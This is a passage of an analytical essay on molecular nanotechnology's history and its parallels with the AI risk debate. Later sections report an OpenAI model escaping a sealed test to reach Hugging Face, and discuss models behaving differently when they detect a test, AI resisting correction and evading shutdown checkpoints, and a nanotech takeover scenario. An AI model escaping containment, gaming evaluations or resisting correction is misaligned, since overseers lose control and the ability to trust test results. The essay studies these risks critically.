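The most direct progress on mechanosynthesis has come from CBN Nano Technologies, a sister company of the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints money and passports. Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) promised C$40 million towards CBN Nano's C$220 million project to develop atomically precise manufacturing. The bank-note company hoped, among other things, for security features that nobody could forge. Freitas and Merkle, who had argued for going straight to mechanosynthesis, co-authored the resulting papers.

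An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny current between them. Doing chemistry with it is difficult because users rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. They used a flat piece of silicon as the moving probe and scattered tall molecules on the surface below, so that each molecule acts as a tip and produces an image of the probe. The researchers know the structure of these tips because chemists made the molecules.

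Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage of atoms arranged as in diamond, and a head of two carbon atoms with an iodine cap. The researchers use a voltage to knock off the cap, which leaves the carbon highly reactive. They then set the voltage to zero, line the molecule up with a chosen atom on the probe, and push the two together a little further each time until something reacts. In the first experiments, the molecule pulled a single hydrogen atom off the silicon in 27 of 28 trials.

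In 2026 the group began to add atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms electrically to open a site. When they brought the molecule up to the site, its carbon pair bonded to the silicon, and when they pulled the molecule away, the pair came off the cage and stayed on the silicon. They did this nine times to draw an X out of 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair on top of a first, making a chain of four carbons, and then made another chain beside it. The structures did not change over days of observation at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

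The success rates for the four steps in that last sequence were 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Multiplied together, they give about a 70% chance of getting through all four.

Preparing the site made a large difference. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that, on bare silicon, the same molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). It often pulled out a silicon atom instead, so they could plan only about five steps ahead. They then made a different molecule, with carbon in place of a germanium atom in the cage, and it removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They credit the single-atom change, and their calculated bond strengths support this, but they had also shortened the molecule's legs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Even after 163 successes in a row, the true error rate could be almost 2%.

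These experiments count against Smalley's finger argument. One molecule, with no other fingers to control the neighbouring atoms, put carbon where the researchers wanted it more than nine times in ten, and released it. Drexler had written in 2003 that atoms fixed next to the reaction could help to steer it, and the prepared surface seems to do that. But Smalley's later point, that few reactions would work reliably, still looks sound. The list of reactions the group has demonstrated has grown but is still short: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon and adding carbon to carbon.

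It is also far from a factory. Cowie and colleagues made 351 attempts across the four steps and succeeded in 327, or 93%. At that rate, a structure that takes ten steps has about an even chance of coming out right, and even a small gear would take thousands of steps. The researchers can inspect their work after each step, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that one reaction had left behind, so some mistakes can be fixed before they ruin the product. But fixing them takes time, and the process is already slow compared with one of Drexler's devices, which would make 351 placements in about a third of a millisecond.

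Each molecule also works only once, so the researchers have to move to a fresh one. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools, make new ones, release its products and run vast numbers of these operations at once, preferably without being cooled almost to absolute zero. Nobody has shown how to do any of this with mechanosynthesis. Still, the carbon chains are a small step beyond the flat surface, and Moriarty's estimate of thirty years to make a small solid object looks reasonable, with eighteen years left.

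### Hall's case that the establishment blocked it

Jones gives three possible explanations for the slow progress. Hostile scientists may have blocked the work, it may have been harder than its supporters thought, or Drexler may have drawn the wrong lesson from biology.

Hall argues for the first. He thinks central research funding helps cliques and skilled politicians take over a field, and that they resist ideas from outside. He calls this the "Machiavelli Effect", after Machiavelli's remark that an innovator makes enemies of everyone who did well under the old system and gets only lukewarm support from those who might do well under the new one. According to Works in Progress, an early planning document for the NNI described the essence of nanotechnology as working "atom by atom". But once there was money to hand out, makers of powders and nanotubes rushed to call their work nanotechnology.

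Some of the record supports him. A trade group did lobby against the study of molecular manufacturing that Congress dropped. In 2015, when the NNI's budget was more than $1.5 billion, GiveWell found no focused programme to develop the technology. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to the subject, had total revenue of $2,194 in 2013.

Hall's broader evidence is much weaker. He cites a negative correlation between government-funded research and economic growth, and a positive one for private research. Rich countries tend to grow slowly and can afford a lot of public research, so the same pattern could appear even if the research did no harm. The correlation also doesn't show what would have happened to one particular technology.

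Jones replies that science is too decentralised for a few eminent people to block an idea, and that "proving Nobel Laureates wrong is a great route to career success". The second point holds if someone can prove the laureate wrong with equipment they already have, but a young chemist who wanted to refute Smalley needed years of funding for an experiment that might produce nothing. Jones partly conceded this when he told GiveWell that the competitiveness and specialisation of American science may work against grand visions, and that pressure for quick returns limits funding for long, uncertain projects.

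He also points out that Smalley and Drexler's quarrel was American and did not constrain researchers elsewhere. If molecular nanotechnology was easy, he asks, why hasn't China built it? Japan provides older evidence for this reply. According to the Foresight Institute's *Looking forward*, a Japanese research society sponsored a lecture tour by Drexler in 1990, the trade ministry organised a symposium around it, and a university near Tokyo was already building a nanotechnology centre. Japan had money, interest and several years before Smalley's attacks, but it did not produce an assembler either.

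I think this second reply refutes the claim that the technology was easy and Americans suppressed it, but it is weaker against the claim that the technology was hard and everyone neglected it. Every government has reasons to avoid expensive projects that may take decades, and American opinions influence other countries, as when the Royal Society repeated Smalley's objections.

### Was it too hard, or the wrong idea?

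Jones finds the practical explanation more convincing. He named his six technical challenges in 2005, and twenty years later he did not think researchers had made much progress on them. He told GiveWell that Don Eigler's success in moving atoms had attracted money, but that funding fell when the hoped-for advances did not follow.

The Ottawa experiments illustrate his first challenge, that surfaces may not keep their shape. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gaps rearranged themselves into a new pair. In another case, the surface seems to have changed while they were scanning it. These changes happened even at 4 kelvin, where there is very little heat to move atoms. Hydrogen-covered silicon was much more stable, so the problem has at least a partial solution, but a designer can't assume that atoms will stay in place.

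The third explanation is that engineers should not have tried to shrink machinery at all. Jones writes that at the scale of a cell, water is thick enough to make inertia irrelevant, surfaces attract each other strongly and everything shakes. Cells use these conditions to assemble their parts, which work by changing shape. Gears and bearings can't do either. He points out that what has succeeded in the laboratory, such as Feringa's motors and Seeman's DNA structures, draws on biology. So does the particle that carries the RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines, which is perhaps the closest thing anyone has to a medical nanobot.

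Works in Progress compares molecular nanotechnology to flight. Birds proved that something heavier than air can fly, but the best aircraft don't flap their wings. That is encouraging for Drexler, who also wanted to abandon biology's methods. But flapping works best at the size of a bird, and cells may likewise have the best methods for machines the size of a molecule.

The success of soft machines doesn't settle this, because far more people worked on them. Soft machines also had immediate uses in medicine and biology, so funders had a reason to pay for them unrelated to nanofactories. And Drexler himself wanted to start with soft machines. Critics dispute the next step in his plan, the move from soft machines to hard ones, which nobody has tested.

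The Canadian project comes closest to testing the explanations, since it gave supporters of the mechanical approach substantial funding. In 2014 Jones had estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. The Canadian plan came to roughly US$170 million over five years. *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (Henderson, 2019) reports the company's chief counsel as saying that the idea was decades old but nobody had been willing to pay to find out whether it worked. The government's share was less than a fifth, so Hall could claim the project as a victory for private research, though any government help is awkward for him.

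With the money, the researchers took several steps that nobody had reported before, but the five years ended in 2024, and two years later they were still describing their work as a prerequisite for eventual products. I take this as evidence that neglect and difficulty both mattered, because the money should have produced rapid progress towards a factory if hostility had been the only obstacle, and nothing if mechanosynthesis had been hopeless. This is only one project, and its results come from a company that treats the underlying data as its property, so I wouldn't try to estimate how much each contributed.

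### What forty years can decide

The lack of a nanofactory after forty years is strong evidence against predictions that the technology would arrive soon under ordinary conditions. Kurzweil made such a prediction, and he was wrong. It is much weaker evidence against Drexler's claim that a large, focused programme might build a nanofactory in ten years. The Canadian project is the closest publicly known example of such a programme, and even if we count it, the ten years run until 2029. It also used scanning probes, which were not Drexler's preferred route.

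The missed predictions count least against the claim that the technology is feasible in principle, because so few people were trying to build it. Jones objected to this argument in 2005. He granted that no funding agency had supported an openly Drexlerian project, but said that a huge amount of other research on surfaces, clusters and single molecules bore directly on the proposals in *Nanosystems*. He is right that this research was relevant. It can expose a bad assumption about friction or the stability of a surface, and any design has to be consistent with it. But nobody doing that research was trying to build a nanofactory, so the absence of one is little evidence about whether one can exist.

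Smalley's "never" is untested for the same reason. He said that a self-copying mechanical robot was impossible, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has seriously tried to build one. His supporters therefore can't treat the lack of such a robot as a successful prediction, just as Drexler's can't treat the lack of a refutation as proof. Smalley had been less absolute in 1997, when he told the Los Angeles Times that a robot's finger could not build with atoms by itself, but that with a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of it, "I think you can do it."

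## How far does the AI risk debate resemble this one?

While molecular manufacturing progressed slowly, AI replaced it in arguments about the future. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk, Drexler (2018) said that for years people could discuss nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and added, "Now it's the other way around." By then he was working on AI himself at Oxford, across the hall from Bostrom.

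Other people compare the two subjects to give advice about AI. Their advice differs because they disagree about what happened to nanotechnology.

In *Techno-pipe dreams*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the science writer Philip Ball thinks the public is falling for the same story twice. He likens the fear of grey goo in the late 1990s to the fear of superintelligent AI now. Both fears came with promises of abundance and immortality, which Kurzweil promoted in each case.

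Jones saw beliefs about nanotechnology and AI overlap at a Foresight Institute meeting in San Francisco in 2005. He describes it in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his Soft Machines review of Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Most people at the meeting expected Drexler's nanotechnology to end disease and ageing, and intelligent machines to merge with humanity or surpass it. The audience included dot-com millionaires and a congressman or two. Twenty years later, Jones writes, people with similar beliefs command hundreds of billions of dollars and include a vice-president.

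The two debates share an ancestry, but we can't infer from that whether the predictions about AI are right. Kurzweil was wrong about nanotechnology, but his AI forecast is not due until 2029, and researchers have come much further towards superhuman AI than towards a nanofactory.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) want people who worry about AI's present harms to cooperate with those who worry about its distant ones. They warn that public quarrels may "poison the well" by leading officials to treat a divided field as a set of interest groups. Their cautionary example is nanotechnology, where they say the exchange between Drexler and Smalley left the field with a lasting caricature. They contrast it with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, and with the scientists whose united opposition to missile defences prepared the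 way for a 1972 arms treaty.

Nanotechnology fits their story badly. Congress had already dropped the study of molecular manufacturing from the 2003 Act when the exchange appeared. Drexler's side lost influence, but the field as a whole did not, and funding for nanoscale research kept growing afterwards.

Their remedy would have suited the nanotechnology debate better than their diagnosis does. They recommend what legal scholars call an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Drexler wanted money for mechanosynthesis because he expected it to work, and Jones would have given $2 million to preliminary studies because he doubted it, so both could have signed the same funding request.

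Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley think nanotechnology is an example to copy. Maynard helped to lead the US government's work on the technology's risks. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, the two recall that the field faced protests, fears about jobs and a bombing campaign against researchers. They credit its later success to early engagement with activists, educators and other outsiders, and complain that American politicians have mainly consulted company bosses and technical experts about AI.

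They don't compare nanotechnology with a similar field that skipped public consultation, so they can't rule out that it would have prospered anyway. They praise the 2003 Act for requiring broad participation, but a trade group had lobbied privately to keep Drexler's question out of it, and the public got a say about nanoparticles but not about assemblers.

### Can language models get there?

Smalley said "never" about assemblers, and Becker is nearly as firm about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to the Soft Machines review, he insists they cannot develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever a human mind can do. He thinks their apparent consciousness is an illusion, like seeing Elvis Presley in burnt toast.

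Becker's claim is narrower than Smalley's. Smalley ruled out a machine however anyone might build it, while Becker rules out only one route, so a different kind of program could still succeed. His point about consciousness has little to do with danger, because a system could plan a cyberattack or help design a weapon without experiencing anything.

Jones is more careful, and thinks Becker may be too dismissive of language models. He says of Drexler's machines that we should always be wary of calling something impossible unless scientific law absolutely prohibits it. No known law prohibits AGI. The human brain plays roughly the same role in this debate as the ribosome did in Drexler's. It proves that physics allows general intelligence, but not that physics allows something far more capable, or that anyone can achieve that with a language model.

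### Arguing with a version nobody holds

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos about AI. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt or strictly control its development. Another, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, calls for AI to advance as fast as possible. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities.

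They found that Andreessen often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and links their concerns to Frankenstein and the Terminator. Much like Smalley's self-replicating nanobot, Frankenstein and the Terminator represent the version of the worry that most people have heard of but few serious critics hold.

Oldenburg and Papyshev similarly write that all three groups present the technology's path as predetermined. But they also report that MIRI wants an international effort to stop or regulate it, and that DAIR says people can refuse harmful systems. Both positions assume that people can change the technology's path.

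Drexler's critics had some excuse for confusion because he had changed his design and kept using loose language. People who warn about AI have also used language loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing.

The philosophers also separate two dangers that people often confuse. The first is that people might have an accident with AI or misuse it, for example if a small group used it to help make a biological weapon. The second is that an AI system might pursue goals of its own that conflict with human interests. The argument that AI has no will of its own, even if correct, applies only to the second danger.

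### Who gains from the alarm?

*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes how the argument over motives intensified in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He said that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

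In October, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed this story on the public. The industry may have amplified the story, but it didn't invent it. In his own history of the idea, Ball mentions two books by people outside the industry. Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), was an academic philosopher, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is by the president and the founder of MIRI, which wants the AI companies stopped.

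Ball (2026) had made a better case a few weeks earlier in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but denied that working in the industry made them good judges. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test. Ball replied that he could have made up that story without inside knowledge. He also complained that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

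These are good questions about the argument rather than the person. Ball was less convincing when he suggested that alarm might be a way to sell the technology, because people would assume that anything able to end civilisation must be impressive. Drexler's supporters said Smalley denied a danger to protect his funding, while critics of AI companies say the companies exaggerate a danger to attract funding. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the risks of their products.

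A commercial motive can equally explain a warning or silence. As with Smalley, the motive is a reason to give the speaker's word less weight, but it is not evidence about the danger. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity because he gave up a job, though it does not show that he is right.

### What counts as AGI, and as safety?

Jones agrees with Becker that "AGI" has become a slippery term. In his Soft Machines review, he writes that a decade ago anyone who discussed AGI would have assumed it had agency and some kind of consciousness. Becker quotes a definition now common in Silicon Valley: a machine that can do any economically productive thing a human does. Jones finds this definition vague and much weaker.

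His account of the history is doubtful, because in 2014 Bostrom defined superintelligence purely by how well it performs, without requiring consciousness. The newer definition of AGI isn't weak. A machine that could do every paid job could do AI research, run power stations and make computer chips, and most of the feared scenarios require nothing more than that.

Still, the confusion has practical effects. A company could announce AGI under a modest definition while its investors assume a more ambitious one, much as agencies could report more spending on "nanotechnology" by relabelling work they already funded. The online essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* describes a related problem, in which people choose a harder test each time a program passes a supposed test of intelligence, such as beating the world chess champion or passing for human in conversation.

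The essay also argues that AI companies are more closely tied to the term "artificial intelligence" than nanotechnology companies were to "nano." Makers of screens and vaccines could drop the word and go on selling the same products. An AI company can hardly stop claiming intelligence, because that claim has been part of the field's name since the 1950s.

The meaning of "AI safety" has shifted too. Some people use the term for everything from biased decisions to human extinction, and others only for the most serious dangers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Anyone who compares spending on "AI safety" across countries or years has to check what each figure covers.

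Arguments about such words can take a lot of time. The World Economic Forum (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who had worked on nanotechnology and wished that he and his colleagues had worried less about the "ology" and more about which things were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said.

### Paperclips

In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the newspaper columnist Neil Steinberg put that question to Google's chatbot Gemini. It listed four kinds of catastrophe, starting with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2003. In it, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI turns all the matter on Earth, including us, into paperclips.

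Bostrom's paperclip story resembles grey goo in that both end with the planet turned into something useless, and both are easy to retell and laugh at. But Drexler meant grey goo as something that might physically happen, whereas Bostrom was illustrating the principle that a harmless-sounding goal can have terrible results if a powerful system pursues nothing else. People can accept that principle without expecting the paperclip scenario to happen, so showing that the scenario is silly refutes less than showing that grey goo would overheat.

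The press had a new vivid story in 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its test. Ball complains that many journalists portrayed the model as a villain that had "gone rogue" and wrote little about the company that set up the test.

Such stories draw attention away from less dramatic dangers. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that grey goo had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition. Franzen similarly worries less that AI will kill everyone than that some people will use it to oppress and kill others.

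Drexler's view of AI is close to this. In his 2018 talk he objected to picturing a single agent, "The AI", that decides the future of the universe. He expected a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. A translation program might encode all of chemistry and a great deal about human motives, yet only translate text. He accepted that many useful services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents, but he thought people should worry more about what human decision makers would do with these tools.

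This is roughly the move he had made from the assembler to the nanofactory. Both times he replaced a free-roaming machine with a system of specialised parts under human direction, and misuse remained possible. He can't guarantee that people will build AI his way, though. Manufacturers have no use for a machine that gathers its own materials in the wild, but many customers want an AI agent that can act on its own.

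### The sceptics' best case

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three popular arguments against treating AI as a threat to human survival. One of the philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development, but the paper states the sceptics' arguments more carefully than most sceptics have.

They find little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and the experiments on newspaper headlines also give it little support. They also consider the view that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, foolish or malicious, so we should address those failings instead of superintelligence. They reply that we may have to study the disasters to learn which failings matter. That seems right, and someone can work on both.

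The argument from checkpoints is harder to answer. Before AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build a superintelligent system, let it control weapons or factories, and then fail to switch it off. The system would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have a reason to keep us alive until machines ran the whole economy. People could stop the process at any of these points, so the sceptic doesn't have to claim that any single checkpoint is reliable.

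Suppose there are five checkpoints, and people have a 50% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the checkpoints are independent, the danger gets past all five about 3% of the time.

But a single cause could make all the checkpoints fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance that rivalry between companies or countries becomes so fierce that nobody stops at any checkpoint. Otherwise, people have a 62.5% chance of stopping at each. The chance of stopping at any single checkpoint is still 50%, but all five now fail about 21% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show why the sceptic has to argue both that there are many checkpoints and that they would fail for different reasons.

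Swoboda and colleagues answer that the later checkpoints would not hold because a superintelligent system would, by definition, be far better than people at planning and persuasion. They suggest it could make money on the markets or sway public opinion. A sceptic can fairly object that saying a superintelligence would find a way round every obstacle is a black box of the kind Jones complained about. When Drexler described an assembler in 1986 that could build almost anything, critics were right to ask how. Defining a superintelligence as better than people at planning and persuasion doesn't show that anyone can build one, or how much its intelligence would achieve against a particular obstacle.

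The earlier checkpoints depend on people noticing in time. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, suggested that humans would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from misuse. The OpenAI incident casts doubt on his earlier argument because, in Ball's account, which draws on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the operators could have switched the model off at any time, "had they been paying attention".

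### Machines that people can test

There was no assembler to test, so nobody could settle the argument by experiment. Smalley's claim that we would "never" see one has gone a quarter of a century without a serious test. AI systems do exist, and a claim about what they can't do may not last long. Drexler gave an example in 2018. A senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had told him that choosing the settings for training an AI system would require human judgement. DeepMind then published a paper in which a program chose them better than people did.

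AI has also received far more money. According to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s*, the NNI has received a little over $45 billion since 2001, and almost none of that went to Drexler's proposal. Investors have put at least ten times as much into AI. If AI stopped improving despite all this effort, we would learn much more from that than we do from the lack of a nanofactory.

People have also seen AI systems misbehave. In the OpenAI incident, according to Ball, the company meant to test a model in a sealed environment, but the model found a way to reach the data platform Hugging Face.

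In his talk, Drexler suggested a safeguard: developers could build a program that predicts what people would object to, and let other AI systems consult it before acting. Such a program might well be useful, but a system could learn that people would object and go ahead anyway, so it also needs to act on the prediction.

Test results can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a new model misbehaves less than an older one in the same test, but says more often that it is being tested. From the lower rate of misbehaviour alone, we can't tell whether the model has become better behaved or only better at recognising a test.

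Drexler's critics had nothing to test in this way, because no replicator has ever escaped from a laboratory, not even a weak one that researchers could study.

Many of the people who warn about AI are also building it, and some have held back their own work. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version until November, citing the risk of misuse. Neither Drexler nor Smalley had a product to hold back. Delaying a release can cost a company money, so it is better evidence of real concern than an essay by the chief executive. But a company that withholds a model as too dangerous also advertises how powerful the model is.

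One advantage of Drexler's argument is that critics can check its calculations. Anyone who doubts that a molecular arm can hit its target can look up the formula in *Nanosystems*, change the stiffness and recalculate. The argument that superintelligent AI would turn against people consists mostly of words. As Swoboda and colleagues present it, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and a system with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running and gather resources. Such a system may improve itself until it is far more capable than people, and it will then resist correction.

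Each step is plausible, but nobody knows how to calculate from an AI system's design how likely it is to do any of this. Hubinger's figure is a judgement, so a critic can disagree with it but has no calculation to check for errors. AI companies have working systems, but they have no theory of what those systems will do that is comparable to Drexler's detailed calculations for devices that had not been built.

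Testing only partly makes up for this. If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in a thousand tries. If people then give it 10 million similar tasks a day, it could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day. The estimate also holds only if the system behaves the same way in use as in the tests, and a system that can recognise a test may not.

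### Do today's failures tell us about superintelligence?

A sceptic can accept that AI systems misbehave but deny that this has much to do with human extinction. Ball reports Mitchell's explanation of the OpenAI incident, which is that the engineers had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She concludes that "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place." On this view, the company was careless, and the incident doesn't show that the program was beyond anyone's control.

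Stix and Maas ask whether the failures of present systems are small-scale examples of the trouble that advanced AI would cause, or whether that is an unwarranted extrapolation. Drexler's critics had a similar doubt about extrapolating from ribosomes. A chatbot that cheats in a test doesn't prove that a superintelligent system would seize power. A more capable system might even behave better because it would understand more clearly what people wanted.

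Such incidents can make the larger claim more likely, though the sceptic is right that they don't establish it. People who worry about AI had predicted for years that systems would take steps their makers didn't want in order to reach a goal. If researchers had looked hard and found no such behaviour, that would have counted against the worry, so finding such behaviour must count somewhat in its favour.

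Incidents like OpenAI's may be only weak evidence that advanced AI will be hard to control. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be. If it will be, the chance of seeing such incidents by now might be 90%. If it won't be, the chance might still be 60%, because careless engineering causes them too. Seeing them would then raise that person's estimate from 50% to 60%. Mitchell's explanation is a good reason to think such incidents are likely even if AI won't be hard to control, but they would have to be nearly as likely in that case as in the other to be irrelevant.

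Testing successive AI systems also answers the sceptic better than citing any single incident. AI companies keep releasing somewhat more capable systems, so researchers can run the same tests on each and see whether the failures become rarer or harder to detect. Nobody can check Drexler's route this way, because nobody has built a machine halfway between a protein and a diamond gear that would show whether the route is getting easier or harder.

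That can narrow the gap between present systems and a superintelligent one, but not close it. At some point people would have to find out whether they can control a system capable of defeating their controls, and, as Swoboda and colleagues note, they would probably get only one chance.

### Choosing an analogy after the fact

People compare AI with many things besides nanotechnology. Within ten days in September 2026, Lind (2026) likened the fear of AI to the panic over covid in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, and in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* the blogger nescio13 (2026) likened it to the alarm over nuclear weapons, which many people who worked on related technology had shared. Kitson (2026) listed both grey goo and killer robots among overblown panics about new technology in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*.

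The choice of comparison largely decides the answer. A sceptic can say that people worried for forty years about a nanotechnology machine that never came, while a worried person can say that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and that the physicist Leo Szilard had been right to warn about it in advance. There have been so many warnings about technology that both can always find a precedent that supports their view, whether or not AI is dangerous, so finding one is not evidence either way.

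Grey goo is also a poor example of a false alarm. Drexler warned about what might happen if people built self-copying assemblers, and since nobody has built any, his warning hasn't been tested. The AI debate is different because companies are building AI.

Even a clear false alarm would prove little by itself. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate how often something happens from very few cases, starting from complete ignorance. We add one to the number of times it has happened, add two to the number of cases, and divide the first by the second. With no cases, the estimated chance that a warning of this kind comes true is one in two. After one false alarm, it falls to one in three. If we then add the atomic bomb as a warning that came true, it returns to one in two. The rule also assumes that the cases are alike in the ways that matter, and people dispute whether AI is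 like the earlier cases in those ways.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts the usual objections that there is only one nuclear history, that nobody can rerun it with a different decision, and that the surviving records may be biased. But she argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies are very different, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against policies that failed, and make bold proposals easier to discuss.

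Her method favours this conclusion because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI. Anyone who studied nuclear history and found nothing to recommend would be missing from the 43. Her examples are more convincing than the count. One is the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Soviet spies got its secrets despite extraordinary security. Ord concludes that an AI developer shouldn't rely on secrecy to keep rivals far behind and so leave safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system.

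That lesson depends on valuable secrets, determined rivals and a lead that can disappear quickly, so it could apply to AI even if AI isn't like a bomb. We can check whether AI development meets those conditions.

In the nanotechnology debate, the British panel treated a lack of experimental progress as evidence against Drexler's machines, though hardly anyone had funded experiments. This pattern depends on a lack of funding, so it doesn't apply to AI in general, but it could apply to a neglected line of AI research. The panel also based its idea of an assembler largely on a public quarrel. The same could happen with any subject that officials learn about from the news, and Ball thinks it is happening with AI.

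## Why does nanotechnology still appear in arguments about AI catastrophe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has used nanotechnology to explain how a superintelligence might kill everyone. In a 2022 essay, he imagined an AI designing "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. They copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world unnoticed, and then kill everybody at once.

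Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably think of something better, so he isn't offering it as a forecast. Drexler also calculated lower bounds, but on what a machine could do once somebody had built it. Because Yudkowsky is arguing about what an AI could do, he also has to assume that the AI can find a development pathway and that it can follow the pathway before anyone stops it. *Nanosystems* doesn't establish either assumption.

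### The 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, makes most of its case for nanotechnology in an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Much of it is Drexler's argument about evolution and the wheel, with better examples. If an improvement requires five genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one animal in 100,000 has all five, which is too few for selection to spread the combination. An engineer could make all five changes at once, but that doesn't show that Drexler's machines would work.

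Yudkowsky and Soares admit that even if a machine is physically possible, an early superhuman AI might not be able to build it. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because the problem looks to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They add that this guess isn't critical to the book, since humanity would lose even without such a technology. They also say their fictional takeover doesn't assume a general ability to build with atomic precision.

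But *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier's review for the magazine *Asterisk*, quotes the takeover story as including "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond". The two accounts are compatible if the AI in the story wins by other means and gets the machines afterwards. Even so, Collier, who takes AI risk seriously, calls that phrase a "Yudkowsky classic" and doesn't mean it as a compliment.

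### What a physicist found

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal looked into how close anyone was to building such things. titotal found no scientific papers that used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which Yudkowsky seems to have coined in 2021, but there was real research behind it by Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration. The group had hoped to have mechanosynthesis working in parallel by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

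Its listed publications were all theoretical. In one, the researchers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but when the tool pulled back, ripping the pair off took less energy than leaving it behind. A tool with germanium at its tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. Two tools would also fuse if their tips met. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

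Moriarty, whose long correspondence with Phoenix had led to his experiments, explained to titotal why his group gave up on diamond. In ten months they got only a few blurry images of the surface. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can often restore it by pushing it gently into the silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The simulations of carbon placement would not have revealed this problem.

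titotal guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. AI might speed up the calculations and help to run the microscopes, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what had gone wrong. An AI that tried to build such machines in secret would stand a good chance of getting caught. titotal limited most of this analysis to the next decade or so and assumed no sudden explosion in AI's abilities, which is the very thing Yudkowsky fears.

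Some of the review is now out of date. titotal called the research "fairly dead", but the Ottawa group was already working on it and has since put carbon pairs on silicon. The group dealt with unreliable tips by inverting the usual microscope arrangement. This supports Yudkowsky a little, because the group used a clever idea to overcome an obstacle that had held up a good laboratory, and he expects a superintelligence to have many such ideas, but the group also needed years of laboratory work.

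### Could hard machines outcompete life?

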